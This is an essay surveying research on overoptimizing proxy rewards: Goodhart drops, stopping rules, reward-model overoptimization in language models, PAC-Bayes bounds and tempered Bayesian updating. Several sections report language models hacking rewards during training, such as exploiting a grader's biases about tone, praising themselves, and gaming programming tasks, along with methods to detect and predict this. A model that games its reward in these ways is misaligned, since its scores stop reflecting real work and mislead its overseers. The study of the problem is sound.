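| Start at b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| First bend | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.35 | 1.556 |
| Second bend | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 5.51 | 1.562 |
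| End | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.50 |

V falls only on the last stretch, where the agent replaces C, worth 2, with D.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such drops are in four families of small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, environments with random transitions, and trees. In each environment, they drew two random rewards and mixed them in ten proportions, which gave proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then increased the optimization pressure by weakening an entropy bonus or sharpening a softmax rule. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop.

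Every policy on these curves except the last is a soft policy, so in about a fifth of the cases some soft policy earned more V than the strongest optimizer. This share depends on how the experimenters sampled environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. Drops were larger for more distant proxies and for agents that discounted the future less, but both relationships were weak. The number of states made no significant difference.

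### A stopping rule based on the angle

Suppose the designers don't know V but are confident that its angle from U is at most θ. Let φ be the angle between the next step of training and U. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then ‖U‖·cos φ, where ‖U‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. The angle between the step and V is at most φ + θ. V can't fall if this is 90° or less, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. If cos φ is smaller, some true reward within θ of the proxy does fall. The designers should therefore stop before the first step for which

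(gain in U) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖U‖.

For example, let ‖U‖ = 1 and suppose four successive steps gain 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 in proxy reward per unit of distance. The table gives the lowest and highest possible change in V per unit of distance when the true reward has the same length as the proxy.

| Step | Gain in U | Change in V, θ = 30° | Change in V, θ = 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
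| 2 | 0.8 | 0.39 to 0.99 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.11 to 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.32 to 0.66 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

At θ = 30° the threshold is 0.5, so training stops after two steps. At θ = 10° it is 0.17, and the agent takes all four. (The paper's pseudocode appears to have the comparison reversed, which would halt training while the gains are still large. The theorem and its corollary give the rule as stated here.)

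The rule is pessimistic. At θ = 30°, it stops before a third step that might have raised V by 0.80 per unit, because that step might also have lowered V by 0.11.

The rule rests on a worst-case argument that requires a concave path, meaning the gain per unit never rises. Every step before the stopping point raises V for every true reward within θ of the proxy, so stopping sooner would be worse whichever of them is correct. Every later step lowers V for at least one of them. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the stopping point maximizes the worst-case true reward. This is exact if the rule stops training at the first bend. After several bends, a step can lower V for one candidate reward while raising it for the candidate with the lowest V, so the worst case may keep improving for a while after the rule has stopped training.

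In the four-action example with D worth 1.5, the angle is 55° and the threshold is 0.82 of the proxy's length. The three stretches gain 1, 0.821 and 0.62 of that length, so the rule stops at the second bend, where V is highest. If the designers had set θ at 30°, the agent would have continued to D.

If D is worth nothing, the angle is 103° and V falls from the start. Yet the correlation between U and V under b is 0.77, which makes the proxy look fairly good. The correlation weights each action by how often b takes it, while the angle weights D and A equally. Errors on rare actions therefore affect the angle even when they have little effect on the correlation, but designers can't estimate the angle just by sampling from b.

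Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty that covers all policies, not just those on one training path. Split a policy's occupancy measure into its length along U and its length at right angles to U. A policy has the best worst case over true rewards within θ exactly when it maximizes

(length along U) − tan θ · (length at right angles to U).

This has the same form as the exact bound for correlated proxies, with cos θ in place of r, but its measure of length does not depend on b.

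The stopping rule prevented the Goodhart drop in every simulation, but it gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases account for most of the average there. The experimenters could calculate the angle because they knew both rewards, but designers have to estimate it. If they set θ too small, the guarantee fails and the agent can do as badly as one that never stopped, whereas setting it too large only makes the agent stop too soon.

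Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts evaluate the true reward. They also describe an algorithm that gets a better proxy whenever the rule would stop training, and then continues training. If the successive proxies converge on the true reward, the agent ends at the optimal policy for that reward, so the caution disappears as evidence comes in, as it does with shrinkage.

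A small angle between the proxy and the true reward doesn't alone make maximization safe. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the angle is close to zero, but the proxy gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a very large reward, but an agent that moves to it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that maximizes the average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal.

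### Overoptimization curves for language models

Nobody can calculate the polytope for a language model, but researchers can measure how V changes during training if they choose a V that is quick to evaluate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects one.

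Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in V closely followed

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

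Larger proxies had a smaller β, so V peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model had little effect on where V peaked, with almost the same KL divergence at the peak for 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in V to extremal error, since regressional error with normal noise would not make V fall.

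The turning point depends on the optimization method as well as the proxy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise V and to lower it, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

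Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL limit K should depend on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and assume that a fraction p of answers suits any given prompt. The gain in V is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

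The first limit follows from the exponential-moment argument behind the KL penalty. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the √(2 log n) limit on the highest of n normal values applies with n = 2M. Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), moving further from b can't raise this ceiling. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37% and the largest useful K from 7.1 to 13.3 nats.

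Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as V and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak V, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. This is strong evidence for very slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact square root. The formula describes a ceiling, so designers can use it to judge when more optimization is pointless but not when it becomes harmful. They found each peak in the experiments by looking at V.

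### Finding the turning point

The search would be easier if V changed direction at most once as optimization increases. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that it does for best-of-n and related methods, though any turning point may be a trough rather than a peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

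The theorem's claim of a single peak is too broad because it covers every bounded true reward V. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score puts it in the top 50% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01% but not the top 0.0001%, and is worth 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then has an expected V of 0.90 at n = 10, 0.09 at n = 1,000 and 0.90 again at n = 100,000. Expected V has a single peak if V itself rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, and designers who rely on the theorem have to believe that about their proxy.

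If designers can measure something close to V during training, they can stop when it declines. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler for shared computing clusters that ends a run after k consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. This needs no theory of the proxy's error, but the evaluation score is also a proxy and has to remain reliable on the unusual answers that the optimized model produces.

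Other detectors look for changes in behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an outlier-based detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. That model won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting which policies the model can reach. Unlike a penalty, which applies even while the proxy is still reliable, a detector has no effect until something looks wrong.

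But exploits don't all appear at the same time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the onset of hacking at the step where shortcut behaviour appears together with a gap between the proxy and a clean reward. Exploits of a grader's biases about tone and wording tended to emerge early, and self-praise later. A stopping time early enough to avoid one exploit may therefore be too late to avoid another.

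Two papers from 2026 try to predict the onset of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) computes a score by probing the model at each checkpoint. Sustained hacking, meaning a rate of 25%, began within about 20 steps when the score was near 0.55 and after more than 60 steps when it was near 0.15. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset, the score predicted later hacking even when the current rate was low, so a checkpoint can look safe shortly before sustained hacking begins.

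*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of hacking before training starts. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled outputs are hacks. Its simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers to each training prompt, and it learns from a few small runs how each batch of outcomes shifts these probabilities.

They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming problems and used it to predict the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen training recipes. The median relative error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the onset from five actual runs of the same recipe. The initial hacking rate alone predicted the onset poorly, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. The simulator also helped them find orderings of the same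 training problems that nearly doubled the time before the onset.

Despite these numbers, Deng and colleagues' method has limited uses. It covers two known loopholes, requires a detector for them, and applies only to new recipes that draw on the same pool of prompts. V may also have been falling for some time before half of a model's outputs are hacks. The method can therefore help designers choose a safer recipe, but it doesn't show where V peaks.

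### When stopping early equals a penalty

Gao and colleagues also compared early stopping with explicit KL penalties of various sizes. V depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A penalty made V settle sooner, much as early stopping would. At a given KL, the penalized agents had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher V, so their scores were more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

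Statisticians have worked out a similar relationship exactly for least-squares regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the coefficients. Gradient flow starts the coefficients at zero and moves them continuously down the gradient of the squared error, and it can be stopped at time t. Both methods shrink the ordinary least-squares solution. Along a principal direction in which the data have variance h, ridge regression keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of that solution, and gradient flow keeps 1 − exp(−t·h).

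When t = 1/λ, the two fractions are close. They are 0.09 and 0.10 when t·h is 0.1, 0.50 and 0.63 when it is 1, and 0.91 and 1.00 when it is 10. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that the expected squared error of gradient flow at t = 1/λ is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When each method is tuned to minimize its average error over a spherical prior on the coefficients, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

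No single λ makes the fractions equal in every direction, but gradient flow stopped at time t exactly solves a regression whose penalty weight in each direction is h/(exp(t·h) − 1). At t = 1, this weight is 0.95 when h = 0.1 and 0.0005 when h = 10, so the penalty almost vanishes where the data are informative. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the exact equivalence to ordinary gradient descent with any step-size schedule.

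Ridge regression's fraction has the same form as the weight w in Smith and Winkler's correction, so stopping a regression early is approximately Bayesian shrinkage with a prior that the coefficients are small. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) derives the stopping time from the data, using essentially the same criterion that would set the penalty in kernel ridge regression, a more flexible version of ridge regression. Because these results are about learning an estimate from noisy data, they support stopping early when fitting the proxy, but they don't show that an agent should stop early when optimizing it.

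For an agent's choice among actions, early stopping is exactly equivalent to the KL penalty if training measures the size of its steps by KL divergence. In continuous time, log p(a) then changes at the rate U(a) − E_p[U]. If training starts from b, the distribution at time t is proportional to b(a)·exp(t·U(a)), which is the Gibbs rule with τ = 1/t. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, discourages each update from moving far in KL from a recent policy, which may partly explain why their penalty acted like early stopping.

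Other algorithms take other paths from the same b. If the agent follows the ordinary gradient of expected U with respect to its logits, each logit changes at the rate p(a)·(U(a) − E_p[U]). At the start this rate is 0.24 for C and 0.05 for D, which the agent rarely tries, so the agent moves towards C first. On the path through the tetrahedron, by contrast, D already has a probability of 0.84 at the first bend. Designers who stop early therefore need to know their algorithm's path to work out which penalty, and so which belief about the proxy's errors, the stopping time represents.

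## PAC-Bayes bounds and the Gibbs posterior

The arguments for a KL penalty so far all depend on a belief about the proxy's errors, and the designers must choose the penalty weight τ to match it. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds replace much of that belief with data. They use a finite sample to guarantee an upper limit on the average true loss of a randomized choice, and the sample size largely determines τ.

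### The bound and its proof

Suppose n people, drawn independently from some population, each give every option a loss between 0 and 1. An option can be a single action or a complete rule for acting. Its measured loss is its average over the n people, and its true loss is its average over the whole population. Before seeing any ratings, the designers fix a distribution b over the options and a number λ above 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution p satisfies

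E_p[true loss] ≤ E_p[measured loss] + λ/(8n) + (KL(p‖b) + log(1/δ))/λ.

Statisticians call b the prior and p the posterior. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves this result and credits it essentially to Olivier Catoni. Because the result holds for every p at once, the designers can choose p after looking at the ratings.

The proof is short. Let c be an option's true loss minus its measured loss, which is the amount by which the sample flatters it. For a single option, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that exp(λc) averages at most exp(λ²/(8n)) over the possible samples. The designers fixed b in advance, so the same limit applies to E_b[exp(λc)]. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

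log E_b[exp(λc)] ≤ λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ).

The last step is the exponential-moment bound behind the KL penalty, with τ = 1/λ:

E_p[c] ≤ (KL(p‖b) + log E_b[exp(λc)])/λ.

In the earlier argument, the designers had to know that exponential moment. Here it follows from random sampling and the limits on the ratings.

The p that minimizes the right-hand side of the theorem is called the Gibbs posterior. It is proportional to b·exp(−λ·measured loss), by the same identity that gave the Gibbs rule.

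### How far a sample lets the agent move

For a given KL divergence, the best λ is √(8n·(KL + log(1/δ))). The gap between true and measured loss is then at most √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)). The table uses n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| KL(p‖b) | Best λ | Gap at the best λ | Gap at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 13.8 | 367 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 429 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

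The last column matters because the designers have to fix λ before they see the data, when they don't yet know how far p will end up from b. They can instead choose ten values of λ in advance and use whichever works best, if they replace log(1/δ) with log(10/δ), which adds 2.3 nats.

Always choosing one option to which b gave a probability of one in a million gives a KL of 13.8. For example, suppose we have a million rules for predicting whether a share price will rise, each right half the time. After 1,000 trials, the best of them will have been right about 57.7% of the time. With equal prior weight on every rule, the bound guarantees that this rule is right at least 48.5% of the time, which is consistent with its true accuracy of 50%.

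The KL term therefore corrects for the optimizer's curse. Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, it doesn't need the right prior, because the theorem holds for any b chosen before the trials, and a badly chosen b only weakens the guarantee. If the designers chose b after the trials and put all its weight on the winning rule, the KL would be zero and the formula would give a false guarantee of a 53.8% success rate.

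### The penalty weight this implies

In terms of reward, let U be an option's average rating in the sample and V its average rating in the population. The bound becomes

E_p[V] ≥ E_p[U] − KL(p‖b)/λ − λ/(8n) − log(1/δ)/λ,

so the penalty weight is τ = 1/λ. For ratings between 0 and 1 and a KL of about 2, it is 0.005 with 1,000 raters and 0.0005 with 100,000. The designers no longer have to pick it by taste, though they still choose δ and have to guess roughly how large the KL will be. The penalty also fades as data accumulate, which the KL penalties in the earlier arguments did not do.

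These weights are small. Suppose 100 people rated the four actions A, B, C and D on a scale ten points wide, and the averages were the usual scores of 0, 1, 2 and 6. At λ = 7.8, or τ = 0.13, the bound guarantees that always taking D has an average rating of at least 4.05 in the population, and the Gibbs posterior takes D almost every time. A weight of τ = 1 would suit two or three raters, and τ = 2 about one. With so few raters, the bound allows an error wider than the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. This argument therefore doesn't justify keeping the agent near b once the designers have a reasonable amount of data.

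The bound also gives only weak support for randomizing. Alquier shows that, with a finite number of options and equal prior weight on each, an agent that takes the option with the lowest measured loss has the same simplified guarantee as the Gibbs posterior. The full guarantee for the Gibbs posterior is better, but the difference is large only when many options score nearly as well as the best one. If there is a continuum of options and b gives each one zero probability, a fixed choice has infinite KL, so the agent has to spread its probability for the bound to be finite.

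The KL in the theorem also differs from the one that language-model developers penalize. For a language model, an option is a rule that assigns an answer to every prompt. If b draws the answer to each prompt independently, the KL between distributions over rules is at least the sum of the divergences on each prompt. Developers penalize the average instead. With 10,000 possible prompts and an average divergence of 0.1 nats, the sum is 1,000 nats, and a sample of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.71 on a gap measured from 0 to 1. A prior that links the answers to different prompts, such as a distribution over a neural network's parameters, may give a smaller divergence.

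### Learning from logged decisions

Researchers have applied PAC-Bayes bounds most directly to systems such as recommenders. A recommender records what it showed and how the user responded, but not how the user would have responded to something else. Designers can still estimate a new policy's value from these records by multiplying each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy showed an item 1% of the time and the new one always shows it, each recorded reward for that item is multiplied by 100.

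Such large weights make the estimate noisy, so analysts set a floor and raise any smaller probability to it. When rewards can't be negative, this only lowers the estimate, so the guarantee still holds. But with a floor of 1%, the weighted rewards run from 0 to 100, and the simple bound becomes 100 times wider. At a KL of 2, 1,000 records give a gap of 5 for a reward that can't exceed 1, and reducing the gap to 0.05 takes 10 million records.

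London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use a sharper bound and centre the prior on the old policy, which is legitimate because the old policy predates its records. Their bound leads to a penalty on the squared distance between the new and old policies' parameters, with a weight that falls roughly as 1/n.

They tested it on image classification, where the old policy guessed a label for each image and the records showed only whether the guess was right. On a data set with 100 categories, the old policy was right 38% of the time. Policies trained with two versions of the new penalty were right 56% and 61% of the time. A standard penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero gave 35%, and a penalty on the variance of the estimate gave 33%. On an easier data set with ten categories, the variance penalty was slightly ahead, but not significantly. When the old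 policy was worse than choosing at random, the new penalty, which discourages moving away from the old policy, did worse than the standard one.

London and Sandler set the penalty weight in this comparison by cross-validation, not from the bound. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, object that this loses the bound's guarantee. Cross-validation also chooses the weight using the same noisy estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. They minimize the bound itself and deploy the new policy only if its guaranteed reward exceeds the old policy's reward. Otherwise they keep the old policy and collect more data.

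This works only if the bound is tight. In tests on four data sets, London and Sandler's bound never guaranteed an improvement, while a bound that accounts for how much the weighted rewards vary guaranteed one in every setting. Policies with better guarantees also had better true performance. Sakhi and colleagues fitted the prior on a separate 5% of the data to keep it independent of the records.

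Minimizing a bound that depends on p only through its measured loss and its KL always gives a Gibbs rule at some τ, because a Gibbs rule has the lowest measured loss at any given KL. Minimizing a bound that also depends on the variance of the estimate generally doesn't. Alquier warns that when a bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it is unlikely to perform well in practice, which may be why many people tune λ instead.

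*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) reports a similar contrast in its experiments. Algorithms that learned from logged data earned competitive rewards and had meaningful guarantees, but the regret bounds for algorithms that learned as they acted were loose.

### Choosing a quantilizer's q from data

Taylor's guarantee for the quantilizer requires an upper bound k on how much the proxy overrates actions on average under b. Designers who guess k are in effect guessing q. One proposal is to derive q from a generalization bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average error on new cases from the distribution that produced its data.

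Suppose the designers know that the proxy is never off by more than 10, and they check the true value of n actions drawn from b and find an average error of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper limit on the average error of 0.05 + 10·√(3/(2n)). With n = 1,000 the limit is 0.44, and in the four-action example the 0.5-quantilizer has the best guarantee. With n = 10,000 the limit falls to 0.17 and the 0.2-quantilizer has the best guarantee, so the agent optimizes harder when the designers check more actions.

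The proposal also covers proxies that give a probability distribution over each action's true value instead of a single score. The generalization bound then limits how improbable the true values can be under the proxy, on average over actions drawn from b. Taylor's proof shows that this average, after adding a constant to make it non-negative, can grow by a factor of at most 1/q when the agent moves from b to p. The agent chooses the p with the best worst case over all value functions within that limit. In toy examples the result was often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent avoided the highest-scoring actions because the proxy was too uncertain about them.

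Loose bounds are a practical obstacle here too. One theoretical bound put a handwritten-digit classifier's error below about 16%, when its estimated error was 1.8%. If designers set q from such a bound, the agent would be very cautious, and they would be tempted to let it optimize a little harder than the bound allows.

The designers also need to assume a maximum error to calculate an upper bound on k, because their sample may miss a rare disaster.

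### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes independent data, but in reinforcement learning each state depends on the previous ones. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) prove a version that accounts for this dependence through the mixing time, which is how long the starting state keeps affecting later states. They note that earlier bounds for reinforcement learning were too wide to be useful when agents planned far ahead. They train agents using the new bound and report that it remained informative on several simulated control tasks.

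The problem is harder when the agent's behaviour moves away from the data used to train the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* splits the total error of a fine-tuned language model into three parts, only one of which is sampling error. Sampling error shrinks with more prompts and more answers per prompt, but the number of prompts matters more. For a policy fixed in advance, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and log-ratios clipped at 5, the upper bound on sampling error is 0.14 with four scored answers to each of 1,000 prompts and 0.09 with one scored answer to each of 4,000 prompts.

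The second part comes from the reward model's own mistakes, and extra prompts don't reduce it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's root-mean-square error on its training data is 0.1. Then this part is at most 0.22 for a policy as far from that data as the 0.2-quantilizer is from b in the four-action example. For a policy as far away as always taking D, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of rewards. The third part arises because developers estimate the KL from samples and cut off extreme log-ratios, so they train on a slightly different objective than they intended, and more data doesn't remove this part either.

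The theorem doesn't account for systematic bias in the labels, because the "true loss" in the bound is only the average of the same measurement over the whole population. As with shrinkage, more ratings don't help if D fools every rater. They only raise D's guarantee from 4.05 towards 6 and shrink τ towards zero.

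## Tempered Bayesian updating when the model is wrong

More ratings make a Bayesian agent more certain, even when its model of the raters is wrong. An agent that suspects its model can choose to learn less from each observation. If θ stands for a hypothesis, the tempered posterior is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ)·likelihood(θ)^η,

where the likelihood is the probability of the data under θ, and η, the learning rate, usually lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. With independent observations, η = 0.1 makes a thousand of them count as a hundred.

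The formula looks like the Gibbs rule, in which a large τ weakens the proxy's influence. So perhaps the reasons for distrusting evidence are also reasons for soft optimization.

### How full updating goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider an analyst with two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80%. The analyst thinks them equally likely, but the coin is fair, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In more than a third of 100-toss runs, one side comes up at least 55 times, and the analyst ends up at least a million to one in favour of one wrong hypothesis over the other. If the likelihood were raised to the power η = 0.1, the odds after 55 heads would be 4 to 1.

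The main example is a regression. Half the data points have X spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is noise around zero. In the other half, X and Y are both exactly zero. The analyst averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and every model assumes the same amount of noise at every X. The correct prediction, Y = 0 everywhere, is among the models, and half the points lie exactly on it. Yet with 100 points the full posterior overfits and predicts badly. It does well when trained only on the noisy half.

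The problem comes from averaging complicated polynomials that have similar values near X = 0 and different values elsewhere. Their average predicts little noise at zero and more noise away from it, as in the data. No single model can match this pattern, so the average gives the data a higher probability than the best model does, even though the average has much higher squared error. In a similar experiment with up to 50 input variables, squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best model. With up to 100 variables, the error took even longer to come down.

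Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order, predicts each one from the tempered posterior based on the earlier ones, and adds up the losses. It then picks the η with the smallest total. For each prediction, it averages the models' losses instead of scoring their average prediction. If two equally weighted models give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, but their average log loss is 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior that is spread over models that disagree. In the polynomial example it chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion gave values near 1 and didn't help.

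Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and say that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study.

### Updating on a loss

Designers often have a score for each option but no probability model of the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that designers can still update beliefs, using any loss that measures how badly θ fits an observation. Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on two observations one at a time must give the same result as updating on both together.

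A simple version of the argument assumes that each update multiplies the weight of θ by some factor f(loss). Coherence then requires f(l₁)·f(l₂) = f(l₁ + l₂), and the only well-behaved solutions are exponentials, so

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ)·exp(−η·loss(θ)).

Bissiri and colleagues prove a more general result. They choose the posterior that minimizes expected loss plus a penalty for leaving the prior, and show that coherence forces the penalty to be the KL divergence. (PAC-Bayes theory reaches the same formula from a bound on sampling error.)

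Coherence doesn't determine η, because the update stays coherent if every loss is doubled. When the probability model is true, the loss is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1. Otherwise the analyst has to set η, and Bissiri and colleagues offer several methods without recommending one. The analyst might judge how many observations the prior is worth, or choose η so that the posterior's intervals match ordinary confidence intervals.

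### Treating the data as approximately right

A fixed η only delays the problem with the fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads is common, and at η = 0.1 the odds are again a million to one.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let η fall as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that fit the model. The analyst conditions on the ideal data being close to the observed data, instead of identical to them. If the analyst measures closeness by KL divergence and gives the unknown size of the corruption an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

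η = 1/(1 + n/α),

where n is the number of observations. The effective sample size, η·n, never exceeds α.

In the paper's example, experimenters test whether a success rate is exactly one half, against the alternative that it could be anything from 0 to 1. They want to tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the rate, which implies α = 1,250. The true rate is one half, but corruption shifts the observed rate to 0.51. The table gives the probability of the correct hypothesis when exactly 51% of the observations are successes.

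| Observations | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 |

If the observed rate is 0.56, far outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects one half once there are enough data. So coarsening protects against errors of roughly the size the analyst planned for. An exploit that fools every rater is a large corruption of the ratings, and with an α small enough to allow for it, the analyst would learn very little from any rating. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of coarsening is that the posterior can be too spread out, for instance when the model is better than the analyst feared.

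### Evidence that tempering matters less, or should go the other way

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing η by checking how often intervals from the tempered posterior contain the best-fitting parameter value. The method designed to get this frequency right was the most reliable. Every method did well in some examples, but in others the model was too wrong for any η to fix. Researchers are still working on how to choose η, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats it as a quantity to infer.

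The choice of η may hardly matter for prediction. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, as the sample grows, tempered posteriors with any η in a fixed positive range give nearly identical predictions, whether or not the model is right. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of normal data with variance 1, using a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. With 1,000 observations, the posterior mean is 0.990 times the sample average at η = 0.1 and 0.999 times at η = 1. With ten observations, the factors are 0.50 and 0.91. The paper also finds that, in small samples, choosing η by predictive performance tends to select one of the extremes, ignoring either the data or the prior.

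These results are consistent with the regression example because the proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best parameter value, and Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failures they found to posteriors that do not concentrate this way. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks or coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate.

In neural networks, the best η has sometimes been above 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that a standard image classifier predicted significantly better with a "cold" posterior, which counts the evidence more than once. The explanations are disputed:

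- *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) blames data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each example, and found no effect without it.
- *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of three causes: augmentation, careful selection of the training data, or the prior.
- *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always indicates underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely.

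If a wrong model understates how informative the data are, the analyst should update more strongly, so a wrong model doesn't always justify a weaker update.

### The KL-penalized policy as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the Gibbs rule as Bayes' theorem. The base distribution b is the prior, exp(U/τ) is the evidence from the reward, and the KL-penalized policy is the posterior, so 1/τ takes the place of η. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the same interpretation when it describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the reward.

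Suppose the agent draws one of the four actions from b, keeps it with probability exp((U − 6)/τ), where 6 is the highest score, and otherwise draws again. At τ = 2 it always keeps D, and it keeps C 14% of the time, B 8% and A 5%. The actions it keeps have exactly the probabilities that the Gibbs rule gives them, so the policy is literally b conditioned on the agent keeping the action.

But other probabilities of keeping each action would produce any other rule that only takes actions b sometimes takes. For example, always keeping C and D and never keeping A or B gives the 0.2-quantilizer. So the fact that the Gibbs rule is a posterior is no reason to prefer it to these other rules. It doesn't determine τ either, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on such settings.

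No one has observed the event in question, either. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish belief posteriors, which give the probability of each hypothesis, from decision posteriors, which are randomized rules for choosing. They prove that a loss-based update is equivalent to Bayes' rule only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on θ. A proxy reward generally isn't a log-likelihood. In the example above, the probability of keeping an action is a likelihood only because the designers decided to keep actions that way.

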